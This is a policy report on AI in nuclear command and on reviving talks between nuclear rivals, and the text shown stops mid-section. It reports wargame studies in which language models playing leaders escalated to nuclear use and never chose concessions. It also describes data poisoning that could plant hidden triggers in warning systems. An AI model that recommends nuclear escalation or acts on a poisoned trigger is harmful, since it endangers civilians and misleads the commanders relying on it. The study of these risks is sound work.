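# Restarting strategic dialogue between nuclear rivals on AI in nuclear deterrence

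## Nuclear deterrence and the kinds of talks that support it

Strategic dialogue means regular official talks between rival states about their nuclear forces, their doctrine (the plans and rules for using those forces) and how these might lead to war by mistake. Such talks need not aim at a treaty. The United States and Russia held them on and off for decades, and Russia and NATO, the United States and China, and India and Pakistan have each had some form of them. Most of these talks have lapsed, so rivals have fewer official occasions to ask about each other's forces just as artificial intelligence (AI) is entering the systems that warn leaders of an attack, advise them and find targets. The case for reviving the talks, with AI on the agenda, rests on older ideas about how nuclear weapons prevent war and might cause it.

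### Deterrence, and the weapons that survive

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation too severe for the attacker to accept. Cortino and Murphy (2026) stress in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the threat works only if leaders can carry it out whatever happens. That includes the hours after a surprise attack. An enemy that could destroy all of a state's nuclear weapons in one strike would have little retaliation to fear, so nuclear states try to keep a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are suited to this because they are hard to find. Acton (2013) found in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that every nuclear-armed state at the time had at least one of the two, even though mobile missiles are generally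 less accurate and carry smaller payloads than missiles in fixed silos.

### From sensor to order

Nuclear weapons that could survive an attack do not deter one if orders cannot reach them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers and links that leaders use to learn of an attack, decide what to do, and send orders to nuclear forces. It has to meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without that order.

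The American early-warning system is the best documented. According to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once, and ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. Staff there first decide whether the signal is a launch, since aurora or solar glare can resemble one. They then decide whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies, and then whom to tell. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, takes this sequence from a 2011 military instruction he obtained under freedom of information law. According to the instruction, the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

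The main safeguard is that assessments of an attack draw on two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared satellites and radar. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this practice, officially called "dual phenomenology". Radar would not detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes into its flight, according to Knight-Boyle, though the exact time depends on where the missile was launched.

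If the staff are confident enough, senior officers open an emergency conference and bring in the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. An aide carries a briefcase with prepared strike options. If the president chooses one, he proves his identity with codes from a card, and the military sends the order to the crews of silos, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After subtracting the time needed for the mechanical steps, some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.

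Other states organize nuclear command and control differently. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), Russia's system is as vast and as old as the American one, China's is simpler and free of Cold War hardware, and in India and Pakistan a committee under the prime minister holds authority over a small number of command hubs. Having few hubs tightens control and gives an enemy fewer targets.

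### Launch on warning

Some states plan for launch on warning, a posture that allows them to fire in the few minutes after sensors report incoming missiles and before those missiles land. It appeals to them because they can launch their silo-based missiles before the attack destroys them and while the command system still works. *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) lists three requirements: early warning good enough to detect and track a strike, forces ready to launch at short notice, and a chain of command that can process the warning and issue an order in time. Logan and Saunders found that China had rudimentary forms of all three but did not appear to have adopted the posture.

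The United States received false warnings of nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and critics of prompt launch argue that a president who had acted on one of them would have started a nuclear war. Defenders answer, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president can always wait, partly because submarines would probably survive, and that nobody today would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. The second point depends heavily on calm relations. Knight-Boyle notes that officers are more likely to take a warning to the president when the United States is already in a crisis, which is also when an ambiguous signal looks most believable.

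### Two kinds of stability

The central concern of strategic stability is whether leaders feel they must hurry. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines strategic stability as a situation in which no state has a reason to be the first to use nuclear weapons (crisis stability) or to enlarge its nuclear arsenal (arms race stability). The definition comes from Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START talks. That 2010 treaty capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it ended in February 2026.

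The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the logic of the first half in 1960. If one side's weapons can destroy the other's, it may gain a real advantage by striking first. Each side knows this, and knows that the other knows it, so each worries that the other will strike only because it fears being struck. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Acton thinks that a frightened state today would be more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike, since hardly any state could carry one out.

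Acton also treats arms races as a slower response to the same fear. A government that worries that its weapons are vulnerable can fire them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, move them within months, or build more over years. In October 1969 the Chinese defence minister, Lin Biao, put his country's nuclear forces on alert because he expected a Soviet attack. In August 1978 the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases, and then dispersed aircraft from them, after two Soviet missile submarines came close to its east coast. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba in 1962 seems to have been partly a response to his discovery that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. In Acton's account it makes little difference whether such a fear is technically justified, because a state that perceives its forces as vulnerable will act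 on that perception, which talks can influence.

Critics have long found the concept too mechanical. Albert Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse complained in 1988 that it assumes countries attack mainly because they misread each other, when wars have political causes. Acton accepts that point and claims only that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that no country feels pressure to fire first. This is a sound defence of the concept, but it also limits what we can expect from talks about forces and doctrine, because they do not resolve the underlying dispute.

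A more practical problem is that governments define strategic stability differently. Moscow and Washington once roughly agreed on its meaning, and in a joint statement of June 1990 they defined it as a lack of incentives for a nuclear strike (Troitskiy, 2021). Since then Russian officials have stretched the term to cover missile defence, conventional forces and much else (Acton compares their usage to "diplomatic spackling paste"), while much Chinese writing ties it to balance and symmetry between the two sides, which China does not think it has with the United States. The narrow definition has lost support in Washington too. *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* (2025), a bipartisan report from the United States Institute of Peace, favours one that includes political relations as well as the military balance. An article in China-US Focus lists the lack of a shared definition first among Beijing's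 reasons for holding back from an official dialogue on strategic stability.

### What strategic dialogue is for

Schelling thought that talking to an enemy about one's nuclear forces was a matter of self-interest, even if it can look like a concession. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), he argued that military cooperation with potential enemies "may offer opportunities to improve our military posture". A rival that is less afraid of a surprise attack has less reason to launch one.

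The dialogue that Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed on in June 2021 is a useful example. *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reported that Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, proposed that the two sides first review each other's security concerns together, then consider ways to meet them, and only then settle a framework for negotiations. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American side in the New START talks, said the goal should be "a good discussion rather than a treaty". The delegates were serving officials who could speak for their governments, and they planned to keep meeting without being required to produce a signed agreement.

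Several other arrangements do neighbouring jobs, and people often run them together. An invented case helps to separate them.

Suppose two nuclear rivals are in the second week of a border crisis. Shortly after 2 a.m., the first state's satellites detect a large rocket rising from a site in the second state with no previously recorded launches. The first state's duty officers don't know that the launch is a test, which the second state's engineers scheduled months ago and nobody thought to postpone.

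A notice sent the day before would have removed most of the doubt, because the officers could have checked the rocket's time, place and direction against it. Advance notice of a missile test is a typical confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret. Governments sometimes write such steps into formal agreements, as Washington and Moscow did for ballistic missile launches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Agreements* lists that agreement under risk reduction, apart from the treaties that limit weapons. Notices don't cover accidental launches or launches that a government is unwilling to admit, and an attacker could send a false one.

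Once the rocket is in the air, only a hotline is fast enough. A hotline is a direct link between leaders or military headquarters, open at all hours for emergencies. The second state can use it to explain what the rocket is, perhaps before any radar has plotted its path. But the first state may not believe the explanation, and the two people on the line may never have spoken before.

Suppose the rocket falls harmlessly into the sea. If the two states have a treaty that covers this type of missile, they will have an implementation body, a standing commission where they settle questions about compliance. It could take up the matter some weeks later. However, the commission cannot consider missiles outside the treaty's definitions, and it ends when the treaty does. Arms control negotiation, in which states bargain over a text that limits the number, type or location of weapons, might produce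 a ban on tests near the border in a few years, but it would do little to explain this test. Negotiators guard their positions and would find it awkward to admit that their own staff forgot to cancel it.

Strategic dialogue would be useful in the months before and after that night, but not during it. At an earlier meeting, the first state's officials could have explained which launches their warning staff treat as threatening, and the second state's officials could have mentioned the new site. Hayes regards the sharing of warning procedures as "a necessary and minimum starting point" if nuclear states are to meet their legal duty to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war. At the next meeting, the two delegations could review the night hour by hour and agree to exchange notices in future, though nothing would compel either of them to tell the truth. One objection to such sharing is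 that a state could use exact knowledge of what its rival's sensors filter out to plan an attack, and officials will hold back accordingly.

All these are official talks or arrangements between governments. Diplomats call official talks Track 1. Unofficial talks between experts are called Track 2, or Track 1.5 when officials also attend in a private capacity. CSIS's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control* grew out of one such unofficial series, four long conversations between Americans and Russians on questions such as whether to start with new weapons or with rebuilding trust. After the hypothetical launch, a retired general from the second state might explain over dinner that it was all a scheduling mistake. Experts might also draft the notification form that their governments later adopt, but they could not promise that anyone would use it.

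Now suppose that the first state had broken off the strategic dialogue a week before the launch, in protest at the fighting on the border. This would be linkage, which means making talks on one subject depend on progress or good conduct in another. Governments use it for leverage, and because carrying on as normal can look like approval. Acton cites a Russian example, in which the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, refused further nuclear cuts unless the parties dealt with every factor affecting strategic stability, including conventional forces. *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Tomero, 2021) notes that in December 2021 Ryabkov wanted guarantees against NATO's eastward expansion on the agenda of the new dialogue. Linkage tends to stop talks when relations are at their worst, which is when a stray rocket is most dangerous.

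Four relationships matter most here, and their differences affect what talks can do. The United States and Russia are up to half an hour apart by missile, and their long line of arms treaties has ended. Russia also faces NATO, an alliance of 32 states, across European distances that shorten the warning of an attack. Treaties limited American and Russian weapons but never British and French ones. The United States and China are about half an hour apart by missile, and no treaty between them has ever limited their nuclear arms. India and Pakistan share a border, so a missile could arrive within minutes. They have never had a treaty limiting their arsenals either, although they have several smaller agreements.

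## How AI enters nuclear decisions and why a rival's AI matters

Computers have helped people watch for nuclear attack since the 1950s, when the American air-defence network SAGE began to process radar data. The newer element is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules engineers wrote in advance. Su and colleagues group its uses in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) under three functions: strategic warning (detecting and identifying an attack), decision support (gathering and analysing information for commanders) and adaptive targeting (finding and hitting targets as the situation changes).

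Well-informed people disagree about how far this has gone. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3. He is a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance footage with AI. A year later Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do just that, though he named no system. The most detailed account lies somewhere between the two. According to Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, has begun to explore how AI could speed up human decisions, but the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3. (Hays is a former Pentagon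 adviser on space policy, and not the Hayes who obtained the 2011 warning instruction.)

The evidence on China is thinner because Beijing publishes little about its NC3. Saalman's SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), therefore relies heavily on contracts, technical papers and press reports. Its executive summary reads as a list of weapons in which China already uses AI, but in the detailed chapters, which better reflect what is known outside China, Saalman often concludes only that AI could improve a weapon or may be present in it.

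### Strategic warning

By the 1970s, American satellites could detect a missile's heat automatically. Hays reports that the US military is now exploring AI to combine data from different sensors and to tell real threats from space debris or reflected sunlight. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that identify missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. It is reasonable to infer that such tools will one day reach the officers who assess an attack, but neither Hays nor Saalman documents a case of this.

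In China, a state-owned missile manufacturer had begun work by 2015 on software that recognises targets by combining data from several radars. Researchers at the air force's Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, very fast weapons that manoeuvre on the way to their targets. American analysts believe that China is building new warning radars and satellites. Saalman infers from what the technology could do that AI sifts the data from this network.

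Better warning could make war less likely. Su and colleagues note that AI might detect an attack or unusual activity sooner, giving leaders more time to decide. AI can't lengthen a missile's flight, so the extra time would have to come from shortening the processing and checking that staff now do. Some Chinese scholars are hopeful too. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that when rivals distrust each other and cannot guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. In 2022, a scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable warning would reduce misjudgement, and that AI could strengthen arms control by making arsenals easier to review.

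Shanahan accepts that such benefits are possible, but he expects the risks to outweigh them if states use AI to make nuclear decisions much faster or to reduce the human role in a launch. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a military uses the minutes it saves to give the president more time to decide or to plan a faster response. Kimball suspects the latter, since the Pentagon describes its aim as "decision advantage", which means deciding faster than the enemy.

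### False alarms, and what a message can change

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). For a given sensor, designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, because an alarm triggered by weaker evidence misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms. Su and colleagues point out that states afraid of missing a stealthy or very precise strike may adopt AI faster and more widely, which is dangerous when the systems are immature.

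The best-known false positive came from Oko, a new, partially automated Soviet warning system. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, its satellites indicated that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors what this meant. Relations with Washington were very poor, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false, but he reported it as false because the system was new, ground radar had confirmed nothing, and he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He was right, and the usual explanation is that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

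Petrov relied on a belief about how Americans would start a nuclear war, which the satellites could not provide. That belief might serve an officer less well today. If Acton is right that a frightened state would now be more likely to fire a few weapons than to attempt a disarming strike, a warning of five missiles would be less obviously false.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much such prior beliefs matter. The following figures are illustrative and describe no real system. Suppose that a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm once in every 100,000 checks. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance after it is:

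0.999*p* ÷ (0.999*p* + 0.00001 × (1 − *p*))

The table shows a billion imagined checks in each of three situations. The prior chance of attack at any one check is 1 in 10 million in calm times and 1 in 10,000 in a crisis. In the last row, a credible message from the rival has cut the crisis figure tenfold, to 1 in 100,000.

| Situation | Real attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
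|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100 | about 100 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Crisis | 100,000 | 99,900 | about 10,000 | about 91% |
| Crisis, after a credible message | 10,000 | 9,990 | about 10,000 | about 50% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Only the officers' prior belief differs, and that is enough to change the most likely explanation for the same alarm from a glitch to a war. Communication therefore affects how officers interpret an alarm, even though it doesn't change the sensors.

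The message has to be credible because an attacker would also want to send a reassuring one. A message justifies a tenfold cut only if a peaceful rival is about ten times as likely to send it as an attacking one. A bare assurance hardly meets that test, but advance notice of a launch would come much closer if it matched what the sensors then detected.

The example also assumes that somebody knows the error rate, which is doubtful with AI. A system trained on peacetime data may perform worse in a crisis, when forces disperse and aircraft fly unusual routes. If the real rate of false alarms rose to 1 in 1,000, the crisis alarm would mean a 9% chance of attack, but officers who trusted the old figure would still believe the chance was 91%.

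The traditional remedy is a second sensor. If two detectors had the error rates in the example and failed independently, alarms from both would raise the probability of a real attack above 99%, even in calm times. But if one AI program interprets both feeds, a single fault could set off both alarms, so the second would add very little evidence. Hays warns that hurried automation could also bypass the corroborating sensors.

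### Decision support

The documented American uses of AI stop short of nuclear command. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced four pilot projects to apply generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) to 15 kinds of task, including command and control and decision support. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the American national laboratories would use its models for research and nuclear weapons security. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions. He also saw opportunities to adopt it in the "nuclear systems architecture" while keeping it subordinate to people.

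China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has bought an automated machine-learning platform for decision-making and modelling. It also uses DeepSeek, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT), for non-combat support. PLA researchers have connected an experimental military AI to two commercial language models so that it could learn more about unpredictable human enemies. Saalman does not link any of this directly to nuclear decisions. The link is an inference from the fact that the same tools could be used for them.

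The strongest advocate of going further is Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to build a model of how Chinese leaders would react to American strikes. In his example, if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan island, the model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input and make the decision themselves. Peters reasons that nuclear strategists already guess how an adversary will react, so if AI can guess better than people, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

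It is hard to test whether an AI model can accurately estimate the chance that a crisis will end in nuclear use. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain against hundreds of wet and dry days, but there have been few nuclear crises, and none between great powers has ended in nuclear use. Planners could test a model on the many conventional conflicts, but they would have to assume that leaders behave the same way when nuclear weapons are involved. Human experts' estimates are hard to check for the same reasons, though experts are less likely to give theirs to the nearest percentage point.

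This scarcity affects how developers build the systems as well as test them. Su and colleagues explain that developers lack records of real nuclear crises to train systems on, so they fall back on language models, which learn from what people have written. Saalman cites research suggesting that this material contains more about how conflicts escalate than how they calm down, which may tilt a model's advice towards escalation.

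An enemy could also tamper with the training data, which is called data poisoning. By planting false examples, it might teach a system to treat a certain pattern of launches as harmless, or a harmless pattern as an attack. The fault could stay hidden until the pattern appeared, because even the developers often cannot trace how a model reached its answer. Shanahan also worries about cruder deceptions, such as a fake recording of a leader announcing a decision during a crisis.

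All these errors would do less harm if people caught them, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes that less likely. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst under time pressure and stress. This is plausible, but neither he nor Kimball offers measurements from nuclear staffs. Hays cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a warning about automated speed. The case is a better example of haste than of blind trust in machines, because the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

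Shanahan's most troubling point is that AI can influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on troop movements, and a colleague might build that summary into a wider assessment that reaches the people who advise the president on nuclear options. Those advisers may not know that AI influenced what they read. Shanahan would require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

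### Language models in simulated crises

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations of eight imaginary nations, all controlled by the same language model, and tested five models this way. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies.

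In the main study of more recent models, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play as leaders of two opposing nuclear powers, both fictional and modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time, from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

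At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still drastic step, which was escalated to full war by a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

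GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another. This is relevant to nuclear command, control and communications, where an incoming missile sets a deadline.

The results are also relevant to the kind of forecasting that Peters recommends. The models often predicted each other well, but they could be badly wrong at the decisive moment. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and predicted that it would use only conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then turned into all-out war.

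The widely cited 95% figure needs careful interpretation. Under Payne's rules, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a large enough lead wins outright. Players also lose military forces in nuclear combat, but territory decides the winner. A player that makes concessions is therefore likely to lose, so the absence of concessions may partly reflect the scoring. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people might also use nuclear weapons freely in a game that rewards it and kills nobody. He acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

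A game of this kind also cannot show how a president would treat a model's advice, or how a system trained and tested by a military for that purpose would perform. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His study does show that capable models can reason fluently about deterrence and still recommend nuclear use, and that a change of framing can alter their recommendations. Anyone who wants to use them as advisers would have to test for both problems.

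### Targeting, and weapons that can find nuclear forces

Most of the evidence on AI in nuclear targeting concerns possible future uses. Hays suggests that AI could help planners revise strike options during a war, or work out which forces and communication links had survived a first attack. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the American Trident submarine-launched missile, and notes that the guidance of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt. But the US Air Force announced in 2023 that it would equip B-52 bombers with pods carrying AI-driven sensors. Saalman also describes a potential use in China's DF-26 missile, which pattern recognition would help to hit moving ships. China's published discussions of AI do not mention its submarine-launched missiles.

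The evidence is firmer for surveillance and for drones that carry no nuclear weapons. China equipped its Jilin-1 observation satellite with AI in 2022 and reportedly identified small objects with 95% precision. Another AI-equipped Chinese satellite tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, though a carrier is far easier to find than a hiding submarine. In the United States, AI has flown an experimental combat drone, the XQ-58A Valkyrie, in formation with an F-15E, a fighter that can carry nuclear bombs. Saalman's suggestion that such drones could one day have nuclear missions is conjecture, as is much of what analysts write about a Chinese "Underwater Great Wall" of sensors and robotic submarines.

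These tools matter to nuclear deterrence because a second-strike force depends on staying hidden. The Tsinghua report of 2018 was optimistic about warning, but it also described Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would use AI to track mobile missile launchers. Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who wrote the report, argued that AI could do damage by weakening confidence that retaliation would succeed, even if retaliation remained possible. They suggested that a worried state might attack the enemy's detectors, feed them deceptive data or hide its own forces better, and they admitted that such steps could raise the risk of accidental escalation.

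Americans have the same fear about their submarines. A 2024 paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps design American nuclear weapons, warned that AI, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could make the submarine fleet easier to find. It proposed exploring a new land-based missile on mobile launchers as a supplement. The possibility that AI could help find submarines is therefore already being used to argue for another missile, even though it may never happen. Su and colleagues add that a state worried about its submarines might instead move to launch on warning, which would make false alarms matter even more.

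States without nuclear weapons can also create this fear. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers of a type that can carry nuclear weapons. Kimball worries that autonomous weapons could strike nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He claims that India launched such an attack during its 2025 conflict with Pakistan, but gives no source.

### Living with a rival's systems

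A state can test, restrict or switch off its own AI but not its rival's, even though it would be the target if the rival's system misclassified a test launch as an attack. It would also have trouble finding out what that system does, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that ranks warnings in a command bunker. Shanahan thinks the perception that a state is putting AI into nuclear command could be destabilising, whether or not it is true. Official assurances that people will keep control of nuclear use are of limited help because governments disagree about which steps that covers.

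Hays describes a further danger when both sides use such systems. One country's software might detect unusual activity and recommend dispersing bombers as a precaution. The other country's software might then classify the dispersal as a sign of preparation for war and recommend a higher alert, which the first country's sensors would detect in turn. Each recommendation could be sensible given the available data, and officers on both sides might approve every step. No such exchange is on record, and similar spirals occurred without AI during the Cold War, but faster systems would leave less time to notice what was happening.

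Neither government is likely to hand over its algorithms. But before an alarm sounds, each can influence what the other's officers expect by explaining what its own dispersals and tests look like and what it would do if its software malfunctioned. These explanations would not sway officers who had already decided that the other side always lies.

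## What human control over nuclear use means

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons regardless of developments in AI. Israel and North Korea appear to have made no such statement. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), a survey of official texts, calls this "a broad but loose consensus". It is the closest rivals have come to agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. But the seven governments mean different things by control and apply it to different parts of a nuclear decision.

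### In the loop, on the loop, and two other terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, such as drones that pick their own targets. Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon can attack only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself while someone supervises and can stop it.

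If the person does nothing, an attack goes ahead with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop. This difference matters a great deal for nuclear weapons because the person may be unable to communicate or dead.

Neither term covers how well the person understands what the machine is doing. "Meaningful human control" is an attempt to include this. States have no agreed definition, but Su and colleagues cite a 2024 United Nations report that lists what many governments think operators need. Operators should know enough about the system and its surroundings to obey international law, and should be able to limit its targets, area and duration of use, change its mission and switch it off. An officer who presses a button whenever a light turns green is in the loop, but has very little control by this standard.

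For conventional weapons, the Pentagon prefers the term "human judgement". Its 2023 directive on autonomy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise entirely before launch. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to draft the directive, says it deliberately avoids the word "loop", which he thinks falsely suggests that someone supervises a weapon all the way to impact. A State Department advisory board gave a similar reason in 2023 for resisting "human control". For nuclear weapons, however, American officials use both "loop" and "human control". Saalman points out that this difference in terms creates a problem for missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

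### Which steps the promises cover

A nuclear decision made in response to a warning has roughly seven steps: detect, assess, advise, decide, authorise (confirm that the order comes from the leader), transmit and execute. A state could have a person in the loop at some of these steps and a machine working alone at others.

The table gives each official wording and the steps it covers on a plain reading. The wordings come from the Arms Control Association's survey, except India's, which comes from its published statement to the Conference on Disarmament (2026).

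| Text | Key words | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, joint paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | All seven, where an action is "critical" |
| US, Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | All seven, where an action is "critical" |
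| UK, defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Decide and authorise; the others are unclear |
| US and China, leaders' meeting, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decide |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Transmit and execute, perhaps authorise |
| Pakistan, comments to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Decide |
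| China, arms control white paper, 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear; the wording is not specific to nuclear weapons |
| India, statement in Geneva, 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" | Decide |
| Russia, report on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 2026 | human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Decide; the others are unspecified |
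| US, NPT report, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | All seven in outline |

The joint paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to the NPT review conference in August 2022 is the most demanding of these texts, because "informing" extends human control to warnings and advice as well as the launch. Its scope depends almost entirely on the word "critical", though, and Su and colleagues note that no state has specified which actions that covers. Deciding that a radar track is a missile would surely count, but using software to remove noise from the radar signal before anyone sees the track might not.

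The American wording has also become slightly looser. The Pentagon's policy chief has said that there will be no successor to the Biden administration's 2022 review, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated the review's promise in its NPT report, but left out the words "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the omission may be only an abbreviation. Taken literally, however, the new wording requires only one person somewhere in the warning chain. The Arms Control Association reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon was planning new guidance on nuclear use, which could settle whether the promise has changed.

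### China, Russia and India

In a 2021 paper to the United Nations, China said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". In 2024 Xi Jinping and Biden explicitly applied this principle to nuclear weapons. China's white paper of November 2025 returned to "relevant" systems, and Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. But Beijing has not withdrawn the 2024 statement, so the broader phrase may include nuclear weapons. The 2021 paper also called for people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time. This would put a person "on the loop", but it does not settle whether China's idea of control also requires a person to approve each attack beforehand.

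Russia accepts human control as a general limit on military AI but objects to nearly every attempt to define it. In comments on a UN resolution of December 2024, it opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the term has no clear definition in international law. It rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement" for the same reason. In *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, a speech to the UN Disarmament Commission, Vorontsov (2026), a foreign ministry official, said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Speaking of military AI in general, he also argued that AI weapons can reduce the harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental state and moral or religious attitudes. In Stanislav Petrov's case, however, an operator's personal beliefs about how a war would start led him to distrust the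 alarm.

Russia's position on nuclear use seems to have hardened in favour of human control. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based nuclear missile forces, told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". His reason was that the forces had not yet fully worked out the use of AI even for some routine tasks, which would no longer apply once the technology improved. By contrast, Russia's 2026 NPT report describes the decisive human role as unaffected by technological progress. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, welcomed this as the first such Russian statement known to its author.

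India also stated a position in February 2026, when Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri addressed the subject in Geneva. Su and colleagues had found no clear official Indian position in October 2025, and Saalman recalled Indian envoys refusing to discuss the subject at all. The Arms Control Association quotes Misri as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, which could include decisions to disperse missiles or raise their alert level. But the published text covers only the decision to use the weapons. Pakistan has gone further than the table shows, because it also endorsed a 2024 summit document that repeats the three-power formula.

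### A president who approves what the software shows

Suppose an AI program combines data from satellites and radars and reports an attack with high confidence. Officers pass the report on to the president, who orders a strike. The decision satisfies both India's formula and the one Biden and Xi agreed on, because a human made it.

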